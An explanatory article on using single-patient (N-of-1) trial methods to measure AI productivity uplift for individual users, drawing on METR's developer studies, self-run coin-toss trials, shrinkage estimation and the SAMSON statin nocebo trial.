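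Other studies of the method have had no better results. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022) found 12 trials, eight of which had published results. Only one showed a benefit in its main outcome, and it had assigned children by clinic rather than at random. Most of the 12 enrolled fewer than 70 patients, so they could easily have missed a benefit. Guyatt has still lost faith in the method, and told Proto that outcomes hardly differ between patients who get an N-of-1 trial and those who get usual care. Kravitz now expects niche uses, such as deciding whether to stop a statin, or whether a cheap drug works as well for one patient as an expensive one.

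The method can still be worthwhile when the alternative is burdensome. Smith, a doctor with an allergic disease of the gullet, faced up to five endoscopies and a diet that excluded six foods to find the one responsible. Smith instead gave up dairy for eight weeks, and the symptoms went away. They returned after a meal of bread pudding with ice cream, buttered corn and cereal with milk. The test was neither blinded nor randomised, but it cost almost nothing and the effect was large.

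Doctors gave up on N-of-1 trials largely because they took too much work and money. Matching placebos were laborious for pharmacists to prepare, and doctors had no time to write questionnaires and review the results. Kravitz and Duan cite an estimate of AU$23,280 in fixed costs for each protocol, plus about AU$600 per patient. Someone testing an AI system on their own work avoids all of this. They do dozens of tasks a month, and a computer can log how long each one takes.

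### A protocol for AI users

For a user who wants to know whether an AI system speeds up their work, the medical procedure translates into six steps.

1. Write down the next task, what will count as finished, and how long it should take without AI.
2. Toss a coin to decide whether to use AI. Count the task under that condition whatever happens, even if the AI fails and the user finishes by hand.
3. Log active time, including time spent writing prompts, checking output and repairing it.
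4. Ask a colleague to grade the finished work without knowing which tasks involved AI.
5. Keep the same model version, settings and tools throughout.
6. Decide the number of tasks in advance, and don't analyse the results before reaching it.

The user has to forecast each task's time before the coin toss, because knowing the condition may influence the estimate. After each task, the user takes the logarithm of actual time divided by forecast time. If the forecasts are good, this division removes much of the difference between easy and hard tasks. The user then subtracts the average for unaided tasks from the average for AI tasks and converts the result back from logarithms to get a ratio, where 0.8 means that AI tasks took 20% less time. A consistent forecasting error, such as always underestimating by half, cancels out in the subtraction.

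The coin should decide whether to use AI on every task that the user would be willing to do with or without it. If the user exempts the tasks that seem best suited to AI, the trial will measure uplift only on the rest. To keep the two groups equal in size, the user can pair tasks with similar forecasts and flip the coin to decide which task in each pair gets AI.

Active time is easy to log when a person does one thing at a time. METR found in its 2026 work that its time measurements were unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once. A person who checks on one agent while another works on a different task has no clear way to divide an hour between the two tasks. Such a user could randomise whole days instead, and compare how much acceptable work they finish each day. This gives far fewer data points, and unfinished work carries over from one day to the next.

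Grading matters because AI can save time by producing worse work. The user will know which tasks were done with AI, but someone else can grade the work without knowing if the user first removes obvious signs, such as an assistant's characteristic comments in code.

Guyatt and colleagues advised continuing the pairs of treatment periods until the drug's effectiveness was proved or refuted. That makes sense for a doctor whose patient is suffering, but it raises the risk of a false answer. If a user tests a useless tool, checks the results at ten evenly spaced points and stops the first time the difference is significant at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly concluding that the tool has an effect is about 19% rather than 5%.

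### Two developers who tossed coins

At least two software developers have run trials like this on themselves. *Where's the Shovelware?* (Judge, 2025) describes one of these trials. Judge had believed that AI made coding about 25% faster, but began to doubt it after reading that the developers in METR's study had misjudged their own speed. For six weeks, Judge estimated how long each task would take without AI, flipped a coin to decide whether to use it, and recorded the start and end times.

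AI slowed Judge down by a median of 21%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Judge estimated that it would take another four months of data to show whether AI helped or hindered. Judge also noted that the figure was in line with METR's 19% slowdown, but this is weak support because a result this noisy could have been close to 19% by chance. Judge's more cautious conclusion is sounder: if AI had doubled the speed of the work, six weeks would have been enough to detect it.

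*Agentic coding* (2026), a blog post by another developer, describes a trial of 52 small programming tasks run between October 2025 and March 2026. The developer forecast how long each task would take, then randomly assigned 27 to an AI agent and 25 to be done mostly by hand. The agent always used Gemini 2.5 Flash. By the geometric mean, the agent tasks took 1.34 times as long as forecast and the others 1.08 times, so the agent tasks took 24% longer relative to their forecasts.

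The post doesn't give a margin of error, but a rough one can be estimated from its averages. If the ratios are roughly bell-shaped on a log scale, the gap between their ordinary and geometric means implies an SD of about 0.66 on that scale. The 95% interval then runs from about 14% less time with AI to 80% more, so almost six months of careful records did not settle whether the agent sped up the work or slowed it down. The developer also sometimes asked a language model simple questions during the tasks done by hand, which made the comparison narrower than AI against no AI. The developer fully reviewed everything the agent wrote and often reworked large parts of it, so someone with lower standards might have got a different result.

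### How many tasks it takes

A standard formula gives the number of tasks needed in each condition:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ (log of the time ratio)²

The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting an effect of the stated size. The table assumes that the SD of log time is 0.6, which is close to the figure implied by the 52 tasks in *Agentic coding*, and that the user completes ten suitable tasks a week.

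| Time saved with AI | Tasks per condition | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | Two to three weeks |
| 30% | 44 | Nine weeks |
| 20% | 113 | Five months |
| 10% | 510 | Two years |

Halving the effect on the log scale quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it. A user can therefore find out quickly whether AI halves the time their work takes, but confirming a 20% saving takes about 226 tasks, even though many employers would pay for a saving of that size. By Handy's count, Anthropic released four frontier models in under two months, so the model being tested would probably be out of date long before the trial ended.

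Better forecasts shorten the trial. If they reduced the SD from 0.6 to 0.4, detecting a 20% saving would take about 50 tasks per condition instead of 113. The user could also test a policy, such as always using the newest model, and accept an average over several versions. That average can't show which version helped, but it is often more useful to someone who will upgrade anyway. Pooling many users' trials is the other way to get enough tasks.

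A user who just wants to pick the better option can also accept weaker evidence. Suppose AI really saves 20% and the user does only ten tasks each way. The trial has little chance of a significant result, but it has about an 80% chance of getting the direction of the effect right. That may be enough for deciding on a cheap subscription that the user can cancel, but not for reporting the size of the saving, because the estimate could be far off even when its direction is right.

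### Skills do not wash out

An AI system's help starts when the user opens it and ends when they close it, which seems to suit the N-of-1 design well. But what the user learns or forgets while using the system can still affect their work in later periods without it. Code that an agent wrote in March can also make an unaided repair harder in April, because nobody on the team knows the code well.

These effects can bias a trial in either direction. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes unaided and 80 with AI, a saving of 20%. If months of heavy AI use slow the user's unaided work to 110 minutes, the same AI will appear to save 27%. If the user instead learns from the AI and needs only 90 minutes alone, the apparent saving shrinks to 11%, even though the user has gained a lasting benefit from the AI.

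*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested how help affects later unaided work. In the study, 124 American graduates solved puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked without help for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, then without help again. One group had no AI. The other two could press a button to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal the correct position of one object. Each request deducted 0.1 points in one of these groups and 0.18 in the other, and each solved puzzle earned one point.

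Practice alone raised the speed of the 75 people who never asked for help from 2.03 correctly placed objects a minute to 3.86, an improvement of 90% in under an hour. A user who learned a new kind of task by hand and then switched to AI could easily credit the AI with gains like these. Randomising the order protects against this mistake. A washout of a few idle days doesn't, because the user won't return to their starting speed.

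The evidence that help reduced learning is weaker. Speed rose by 1.95 objects a minute in the group without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This order fits the idea that people learn less when help is cheap, but the difference between cheap help and none reached only P < 0.10 in a one-sided test, or about 0.2 in a two-sided one. In the final round, people who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had worked without AI, and were about equally accurate.

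Wu and colleagues also report that people who asked for help did worse afterwards than people who never asked (3.42 against 3.86 objects a minute). The experiment randomised the price of help, not its use, and 33 of the 82 people who could have asked never did, so those who asked may have been struggling already. The same problem affects the finding that people who spent more of their time working alone improved more. This is consistent with help replacing the practice that builds skill, but keener participants might have both worked alone for longer and learned faster.

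The puzzles were also far simpler than most paid work, and revealing one correct answer is not much like explaining a bug. Wu and colleagues cite a programming study closer to ordinary use, in which Shen and Tamkin found that AI assistance could weaken people's understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, although some ways of working with it preserved learning.

Tossing a coin for each task spreads carry-over between the conditions, since tasks with and without AI are equally likely to follow an AI task. Carry-over still affects the result, because a lost skill slows unaided work more than assisted work. The trial estimates the uplift for someone who uses AI on about half of their tasks, which may differ from the uplift for someone who uses it for everything or has just started using it.

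A user can at least check for the problem by comparing the ratio of actual to forecast results on early and late unaided tasks. If the ratio changes, either the user's skill or their forecasting has changed. To find out what a year of constant AI use does to a skill, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use AI or go without it for the year.

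## The METR developer trials, read as pooled single-user trials

The two developers who randomised their own tasks by coin toss both ended without a clear answer. METR ran the same kind of trial on many developers in two studies, one in early 2025 and one that began that August. Both studies randomised tasks within each developer, so each is a set of single-user trials with a common protocol. Pooling the trials gives a far more precise average than any one developer could get, and that average helps to interpret each developer's own result.

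### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Developers logged their active time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for, and earned $150 an hour.

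On tasks that allowed AI, the developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Those Anthropic models were near the frontier at the time but are now long out of date, so the result is not a guide to current tools.

The most active developer completed 15 tasks with AI allowed and 13 without, the least active completed one of each, and the median developer completed 17 in total. Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, a weakness that a stricter single-user trial would avoid. If they saved the AI-allowed tasks for the end of the day, when they were tired, AI would look slower than it was. None of them reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues could not rule it out.

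To estimate the effect, they fitted a regression to all 246 tasks:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI on the task and 0 if not. The term with F adjusts for task difficulty, as dividing by the forecast does in the single-user protocol. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1.

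Tasks that allowed AI took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to a regression that corrects for differences in task difficulty. Comparing the average times directly gives a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to the AI condition happened to be slightly harder. Their forecast time without AI averaged 116 minutes, against 106 minutes for the other tasks.

Other checks also found a slowdown. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the estimated slowdown was 25% using the recorded times and 24% using the developers' own logs. Excluding every developer who had failed to finish a task gave an estimate of 21%. About 12% of tasks had not gone through review by the end of the study, but even extreme assumptions about how long their later corrections would take kept the estimate between 14% and 23%.

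### What the developers believed

Before they started, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated the reduction at 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI actually took about 119 with it, but they thought it had taken about 80. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the result. Their forecasts were less accurate than the developers', with average expected savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

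The developers were better at comparing tasks than at judging AI's overall effect. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take without AI had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times for tasks done without it. They also had some idea of which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they predicted a saving of at least a third, and the slowdown was larger where they predicted smaller savings. A user's ranking of their own tasks therefore deserves more trust than their estimate of the hours saved.

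Misjudgement also helps explain how an optional tool can slow anyone down. A developer who noticed that AI was making them slower could have stopped using it, yet 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study ended. Some may have preferred easier work to faster work. One said tasks with AI felt like less effort, although another noticed no difference.

### Which developers and tasks lost most

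Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, mixed or no evidence for nine, and evidence against six. The five were the developers' over-optimism, their deep familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of access to things the developers knew but had never written down.

The evidence on reliability is fairly direct. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major edits to the code they accepted. In the recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, developers with AI wrote less code and searched for less information, but spent time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it.

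Becker and colleagues tested whether each characteristic changed the effect of AI by adding it and its interaction with AI to the regression. AI slowed developers more on kinds of task they rated as familiar, and on tasks they could do without consulting much documentation. One developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at events such as saving a version of the code) for the first time thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. These patterns make sense, but the ratings cover only the later half of the tasks, and Becker and colleagues warned that the study was too small to support so many comparisons.

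Experience with Cursor made no clear difference over the first 50 hours of use. Only one developer had more than 50 hours, and that developer was faster with AI. This could mean that the tool takes a long time to master or, as Becker and colleagues point out, that the developer's unaided skills had faded. It could also be luck, since it is only one person's result.

### How far the developers really differed

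When Becker and colleagues estimated the effect for each developer separately, 75% came out slower with AI. Chance would produce roughly the same split if AI affected everybody equally, so the split doesn't show that AI harms three-quarters of its users and helps the rest.

The width of the confidence interval implies that log times had an SD of about 0.62 after the adjustment for forecasts, close to the 0.6 in the earlier examples. With that much noise and the number of tasks each developer completed, about 70% of the developers would appear slower even if AI slowed every one of them by exactly 19%. The observed 75% is therefore no evidence of a treatment-by-user interaction, but most of the individual estimates are too noisy to rule one out.

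If the effect of AI differs between developers, the average is also less certain for people outside the trial. Araujo and colleagues show that an analysis that ignores these differences can test whether a treatment has any effect at all, but understates that uncertainty. If true effects have variance V, a trial of n people should add roughly V/n to the variance of its average. METR's regression had no such term. If the developers' true effects had an SD of 0.2 on the log scale, METR's interval of 2% to 39% more time would widen to between about 1% less and 43% more. AI would still have slowed these 16 developers on average, but the case for a slowdown among experienced developers in general would be weaker. *Modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, an outside reanalysis, assumes that results vary as much between trials as they do in medicine and economics, and gets a far wider range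 still.

### Shrinkage

A developer who wants to know how AI affects their own work has a noisy result of their own and a steadier average from everyone else. Shrinkage combines the two:

Weight = V ÷ (V + S²)

Shrunken estimate = group average + weight × (own result − group average)

V is the true variance of effects between users, and S is the standard error of this user's own result. If users hardly differ, V is close to zero and the formula returns the group average. If the user has done very many tasks, S is close to zero and the formula returns their own result. Araujo and colleagues derive the weight by treating the group's average and variance as what is known about a person before testing. They then count each piece of evidence in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance.

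A hypothetical user does 10 tasks with AI and 10 without, and appears to take 39% less time with AI. The average user takes 5% less time, and users' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale.

- V is 0.2², or 0.040.
- S is 0.27, as in the earlier example of a tool that does nothing, so S² is 0.073.
- The weight is 0.040 ÷ 0.113, or 0.354.
- On the log scale the user's own result is −0.494 and the group average is −0.051.
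- The shrunken estimate is −0.051 + 0.354 × (−0.443), or −0.208, which is about 19% less time.

Shrinkage removes half of the apparent saving, because a user who seems to save 39% after 20 tasks has probably had good luck as well as a real benefit. The 95% range still runs from about 41% less time to 11% more, but there is roughly a 90% chance that AI saves this user some time. If the user had seen the same 39% saving over 40 tasks in each condition, the weight would be 0.69 and the shrunken estimate would be about 30% less time.

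The next table applies the formula to three developers in the early-2025 study, again assuming that true effects have an SD of 0.2.

| Tasks with AI allowed and without | Standard error | Weight on the developer's own result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

Even the most active developer should therefore put more weight on the group average than on their own 28 tasks.

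Araujo and colleagues illustrate the effect of shrinkage with simulated data on 12 asthma patients, each of whom compared two drugs three times. The differences in lung volume between the drugs ranged from 50 to 348 ml across patients before shrinkage and from 163 to 218 ml after it. Araujo and colleagues then deleted two of one patient's three comparisons. The remaining comparison showed a difference of 132 ml, which shrinkage raised to 190 ml, close to the average of about 195 ml.

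Shrinkage reduces the typical error over many users, but it can make the estimate worse for someone who really is unusual. The standard version assumes that true effects follow a bell curve. If most users gain nothing and a few gain enormously, it will pull the estimates for those few much too far towards the rest. V is also hard to estimate from 12 or 16 people, and the weight depends heavily on it. The formula also treats users as interchangeable before testing. The estimate for a developer who has just joined a project should be shrunk towards the average for newcomers, if that has been measured, rather than the average for people with five years' experience.

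### The late-2025 study

METR began a larger study in August 2025. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trusted its results. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and newer projects. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. By then, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole programming task from one request.

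| Study and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both late-2025 estimates are consistent with no effect, and the difference between the returning and new developers could easily be due to chance. The change since early 2025 is less likely to be, because if the early-2025 and returning-developer estimates were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. However, the 10 developers who returned may not have been typical of the original 16. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

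### Estimating an effect for each developer

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to look for differences between developers and between tasks. Over the whole sample, AI reduced the time tasks took by 6%.

For developers, TFD fitted a model that gives each person their own baseline speed (u) and their own effect of AI (d). The average saving was 7%, and the developer who gained most saved 25%. Because the model shrinks each person's estimate towards the average, the 25% is more believable than the largest raw difference among 57 people would be. The model must also have estimated some variation in d, or it would have given every developer the same effect. But TFD is descriptive and reports no margins of error, and with around 14 tasks per developer, such a model can easily estimate variation where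 there is none.

TFD compared tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour with all other tasks. AI shortened the former by 12% and the latter by 5%. TFD says the one-hour cut-off was chosen after some experimenting to get a larger contrast, so these figures probably exaggerate the real difference. The cut-off also mixes predicted benefit with task length, since AI can't save an hour on a 40-minute task. Still, the direction agrees with the early-2025 study, in which developers also did better with AI on the tasks where they expected it to help most.

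TFD then made a rough allowance for the developers and tasks missing from the study. If half were missing, and those resembled the most favourable cases in the data, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD made this estimate deliberately generous and did not offer it as a best guess. It could still be too low, because the missing tasks may have been unlike any in the data.

### How selection undermined the study

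More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. If AI helps the developers who refused most, the study understates the average uplift. It is likely but not certain that they benefit most, since the early-2025 developers were also confident about AI, and it slowed them down.

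Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Withholding such tasks almost certainly biases the estimate of uplift downwards. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. If the developer withholds the last task, the trial will show no uplift, although AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. The developer might never have started that task without AI, though, in which case the 18 hours are not a real saving.

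Refusals and withheld tasks happen before tasks are randomly assigned, so the comparison stays fair for the developers and tasks that remain, but the result applies only to them. Abandoning a task after assignment is a more serious problem because the tasks completed with and without AI are then no longer comparable. Some developers in the late-2025 study were less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to that condition.

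Suppose each condition starts with five tasks that take two hours by hand and five that take ten, and AI cuts the time for each by 20%. The average is 4.8 hours with AI and 6 hours without. If the developer gives up on three of the long tasks in the condition without AI, the average of the remaining seven is 4.3 hours, and AI appears to slow the work by 12%. METR's regression would correct this if the forecasts had identified the long tasks in advance, but not if the developer gives up on tasks that turn out harder than anyone expected. In the early-2025 study, by contrast, developers failed to complete nearly the same number of tasks in each condition, seven without AI and six with it.

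Running agents in parallel made the time logs unreliable, which could bias the result in either direction. AI would look slower than it was if developers logged the whole time an agent was running, and faster if they logged only the minutes spent typing prompts and left out the time lost switching back and forth. Some developers also told METR that the quality of their work differed between conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote. Writing extra tests with AI would make its benefit look too small, and writing careless code with AI would make it look too large.

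METR judged that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. The reasoning is sound for refusals, withheld tasks and abandoned tasks, which all bias the estimates downward. But it gives no upper bound, and the people missing from the data include the heaviest users of AI, whose uplift many readers most want to know.

### Patients who refuse the control arm

Drug trials have the same problem when patients already believe in the treatment. Some won't join because they might get the placebo. Others join but leave or get the drug elsewhere after being assigned to the control group. Blinding helps in medicine because a patient who may be on the real drug has a reason to stay, but uplift studies can't use it. A patient also decides to join only once, whereas METR's developers could decide again for every task.

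Medical researchers can encourage patients to join a trial by promising the control group the new drug at the end, but this offers nothing to developers who already have the AI tool. Researchers can also follow the patients who refuse randomisation and choose their own treatment. This shows how those patients differ from the ones who took part, though it doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect on them. METR's developers could do something similar by listing every task, marking the ones they won't submit, and forecasting how much time AI would save on each. Researchers would then know how much work was missing from the trial and how much the developers expected AI to help with it.

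The standard way to handle dropouts in a clinical trial is intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they kept to the treatment. Applying this to the developer trials requires an outcome for every task, but an abandoned task has no completion time. Researchers could instead record whether each task was finished within, say, two weeks. Every task would then have an outcome, but a task that took an hour would count the same as one that took ten days.

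### One task, two models

In February 2026 METR listed several alternatives to its design. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, use data from ordinary work, or improve its questionnaires, as it has since tried to do in its survey of 349 technical workers. It could also assign each developer to a single condition for the whole study. That would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but people who dislike working without AI would have even more reason to refuse to take part.

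In November METR reported a pilot of another option, giving everyone the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model.) Each participant used a randomly assigned Anthropic model, either the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

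This design avoids most of the problems in the late-2025 study. Nobody has to work without AI, so enthusiasts have little reason to refuse to take part. Participants don't choose their tasks, so they can't withhold the ones that suit AI. And since everyone works for the same eight hours, researchers can compare results even if some people never finish.

In exchange, the pilot no longer measures uplift over no AI, so it can't show whether Opus 4.6 itself made people faster on this task, or by how much. If Opus 4.6 had made them 1.5 times as fast as working by hand, the pilot's ratio of 1.8 would mean Fable 5 makes them about 2.7 times as fast, but someone would have to measure the 1.5 on the same task with similar people. The 1.8 also depends on session length. Improvements to a script usually get harder to find, and if people with the older model had run out of ideas after six hours, a longer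 session would have produced a larger ratio without any change in either model.

The pilot also drops the single-user design. Each person contributes one result with one model, so the pilot is a parallel trial and can estimate only the average effect. Because it uses only one task, it cannot show how the newer model's advantage varies between kinds of work.

*we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a way to keep comparing work done with AI to work done without it. Researchers would collect about 50 fixed tasks, estimate how long each would take a person without AI, and time engineers doing them with each new model. At an average of an hour per task, this would cost roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much with specialists. Nobody would have to work without AI, but the measured speedup would depend on the estimates. If a task that would take 60 hours without AI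 is estimated at 80, and an engineer with AI does it in 20, the speedup appears to be fourfold when it is actually threefold. Comparisons between models would be more reliable, because the same estimation errors would apply to every model.

Researchers could estimate effects for individuals by giving each person many different tasks and randomly assigning each task to an older or a newer model. Developers might still resent being assigned the older model, but probably much less than they resented working without AI.

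## Making sense of conflicting user reports

Few users take part in trials, so most of what people know about a new model comes from other users. One writes that it is useless for their work, another that it got worse last week, and a third that it has doubled their output. Doctors work with this kind of evidence every day. A patient who says that a new tablet makes their legs ache almost certainly does have aching legs, but the tablet may not be the cause.

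Two honest users could reach opposite verdicts on the same model for any of seven reasons. For each reason, the table gives an observation that would help confirm it or rule it out.

| Explanation | Observation that would test it |
|---|---|
| Different tasks | Each user tries the other's tasks |
| Different model or settings | Both check the version, settings and logs of which model answered |
| Different measures | Both answer the same question and time some of their work |
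| Chance | Both see whether their verdict holds over the next few dozen tasks |
| Expectation | Someone hides which model is answering |
| Selection in who reports | Someone asks a random sample of users |
| A real difference between users | Both run repeated, randomised comparisons on similar tasks |

A real difference between users is the hardest to establish, because the other six explanations can all imitate it.

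### Measures, chance and selection

Microsoft advertised that DAX Copilot, which drafts clinical notes, saved clinicians five minutes per patient visit. In a study of 99 clinicians that Lobentanzer reviews, the tool cut documentation time by about 46 seconds per patient, and after-hours work on records increased. Both figures could be accurate, because the advertised one covers more of a clinician's work than writing notes.

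Asking users whether they saved time may not identify the ones who did. Lobentanzer also describes a study of 252 physicians with AI note-taking tools, of whom 86.5% thought their documentation time had fallen. Their answers had no overall association with the measured change in that time. They may have noticed that writing notes took less effort, which is also a benefit, but a hospital could not use their answers to tell whose time the tools save.

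Chance alone can produce a large number of sincere complaints. Suppose a model fails on 10% of tasks and each user gives it 20 tasks a week. A typical week has two failures, but about 4% of weeks have five or more. Among 100,000 such users, more than 4,000 will have at least five failures in any given week, even if the model hasn't changed. Bad weeks caused by chance should be scattered over the calendar, whereas a real fault is more likely to produce complaints that begin around the same time.

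People with complaints are also more likely to report. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, describes a poll in which over 60% of more than 1,200 votes were for the view that Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. Readers chose whether to vote, and the site ran the poll after covering complaints that Gemini was getting "dumber". If one user in ten thought Gemini had got worse, but those users were 15 times as likely to vote, they would cast more than 60% of the votes. Repeating the poll every month would be more informative, because a steady bias in who votes would affect every round alike. Even then, news coverage could suddenly raise the share of negative votes without any change in Gemini.

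### Patients who had given up statins

Most people who start taking statins to lower their cholesterol later stop, usually because of side effects. Yet placebo-controlled trials with more than 80,000 participants found no more symptoms on statins than on placebo. Howard, Wood and colleagues point out in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (2021) that results from thousands of strangers do little to reassure a patient who has felt the symptoms. Their trial, SAMSON, therefore tested reports of side effects one patient at a time.

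The trial included 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks of starting. Each received 12 bottles, one for each month, in random order. Four contained the statin atorvastatin, four contained identical-looking placebo tablets and four were empty. Neither the patients nor the staff treating them knew which tablets were which. Every day the patients used a phone app to score their symptoms from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable). If a month became intolerable, they could stop the tablets early and carry on with the next bottle. The researchers then estimated what the scores would have been without stopping, since the relief would otherwise have made symptoms on the tablets look milder than they were. Forty-nine patients completed all 12 months, and five of the other 11 withdrew because of severe symptoms.

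| Type of month | Mean symptom score (95% interval) | Months in which patients stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| No tablet | 8.0 (4.7 to 11.3) | None to stop |
| Placebo | 15.4 (12.1 to 18.7) | 38 of 221 (17%) |
| Statin | 16.3 (13.0 to 19.6) | 46 of 213 (22%) |

The patients were right that the tablets made them feel worse, but placebo tablets did so almost as much. Doctors call harm that comes from expecting harm a nocebo effect, the opposite of the placebo effect. Howard and colleagues measured its share of the symptoms with a ratio:

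Nocebo ratio = (placebo score − no-tablet score) ÷ (statin score − no-tablet score)

The ratio was 0.90, so about 90% of the extra symptoms on statins also appeared on placebo. The remaining difference, 0.9 points, could easily be chance (P = 0.39). That P value implies a 95% interval from about 1 point lower on the statin than on placebo to 3 points higher, so the drug itself could still account for up to about a third of the extra symptoms.

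Blinding separated the effect of the drug from the effect of taking a tablet. The months without tablets separated both effects from symptoms the patients would have had anyway. One patient had intense symptoms all year, with or without tablets. Another had almost none, despite having given up two statins before the trial. A trial with only statin and placebo months could not have distinguished a nocebo effect from constant background illness, because either would produce equal symptom scores on the two tablets.

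Patients and doctors often take quick relief after stopping a drug as proof that the drug caused the symptoms. In SAMSON, symptoms fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when patients stopped the statin, and on 60% of those when they stopped the placebo. Informal tests can also mislead because people tend to stop a drug when they feel worst and restart it when they feel well, so regression to the mean makes stopping look helpful and restarting look harmful.

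In *N-of-1 Trial of a Statin, Placebo, or No Treatment*, Wood, Howard and Finegold (2020) had planned to calculate a nocebo ratio for each patient and average the results. This failed because some patients felt no worse on statins than on nothing, so the denominator was near zero. A patient who scored 10 with no tablet, 12 on placebo and 10.1 on the statin would have a ratio of 20. The planned average was 2.2, with an interval from −62 to 67. An independent statistician then advised pooling the scores before dividing. The researchers published both the planned and pooled figures, and the three average scores support the same conclusion without any ratio, so the change of main outcome is less worrying than it would usually be. Calculating what share of each user's uplift an older model could also provide will produce similarly unstable ratios for users whose total uplift is close to zero.

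SAMSON does not rule out that statins cause symptoms in some patients. One patient had extreme symptoms immediately in two of three statin months, and four months on each treatment are too few to tell whether such a pattern is real. HCPLive objects that a trial like this can show that statin muscle symptoms are not real for some people only if it enrols patients with the right type of symptoms. SAMSON accepted patients who had given up statins because of any symptom, although muscle ache was the most common. StatinWISE randomised 200 patients and, according to *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, concentrated on muscle symptoms over three two-month periods on each treatment. Average scores on the two treatments differed by only 0.17 points on a ten-point scale, which makes a large average effect unlikely, but a few patients could still react to the drug.

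Six months after the trial, and after seeing their own results, 30 of the 60 patients were taking statins again. SAMSON had no comparison group of patients outside the trial, so some of the 30 might have restarted anyway, though none had intended to when they enrolled. Seeing their own results did not persuade everyone, as another 18 stayed off statins because of side effects.

### Hiding which model answers

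Users always know whether they are working with AI, but they don't have to know which model they are using. A company could put two models behind one interface and have a program pick one at random for each task. Users would rate the result before learning which model produced it. If they couldn't tell the models apart, any difference in the ratings would come from the models themselves.

Anthropic's scientists used a simpler version to judge Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models. They compared its molecular biology hypotheses with those of models from the older Opus class, without knowing which was which. According to Anthropic, they preferred the Mythos hypotheses about 80% of the time. The model's name can't have influenced them, though a recognisable writing style might have. The comparison also measured only the quality of single answers, so it doesn't show how much more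 research a scientist would get done with the newer model.

Blinding is harder when people work with a model for hours. Its speed, tone and response length can reveal which model it is, and Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as wordier than its predecessor. Researchers can ask users to guess which model they had. If the guesses are right about half the time, the blinding probably worked. If they are usually right, users may have recognised the model's style or noticed that one model was better, so researchers should also ask users why they guessed as they did.

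A study could measure the effect of expectation directly by giving some users an older model under the newer one's name. Participants would have to agree in advance that this might happen, as SAMSON's patients agreed that they might receive a placebo. If they rated the older model higher under the new name than under its own, the difference would be the effect of the name.

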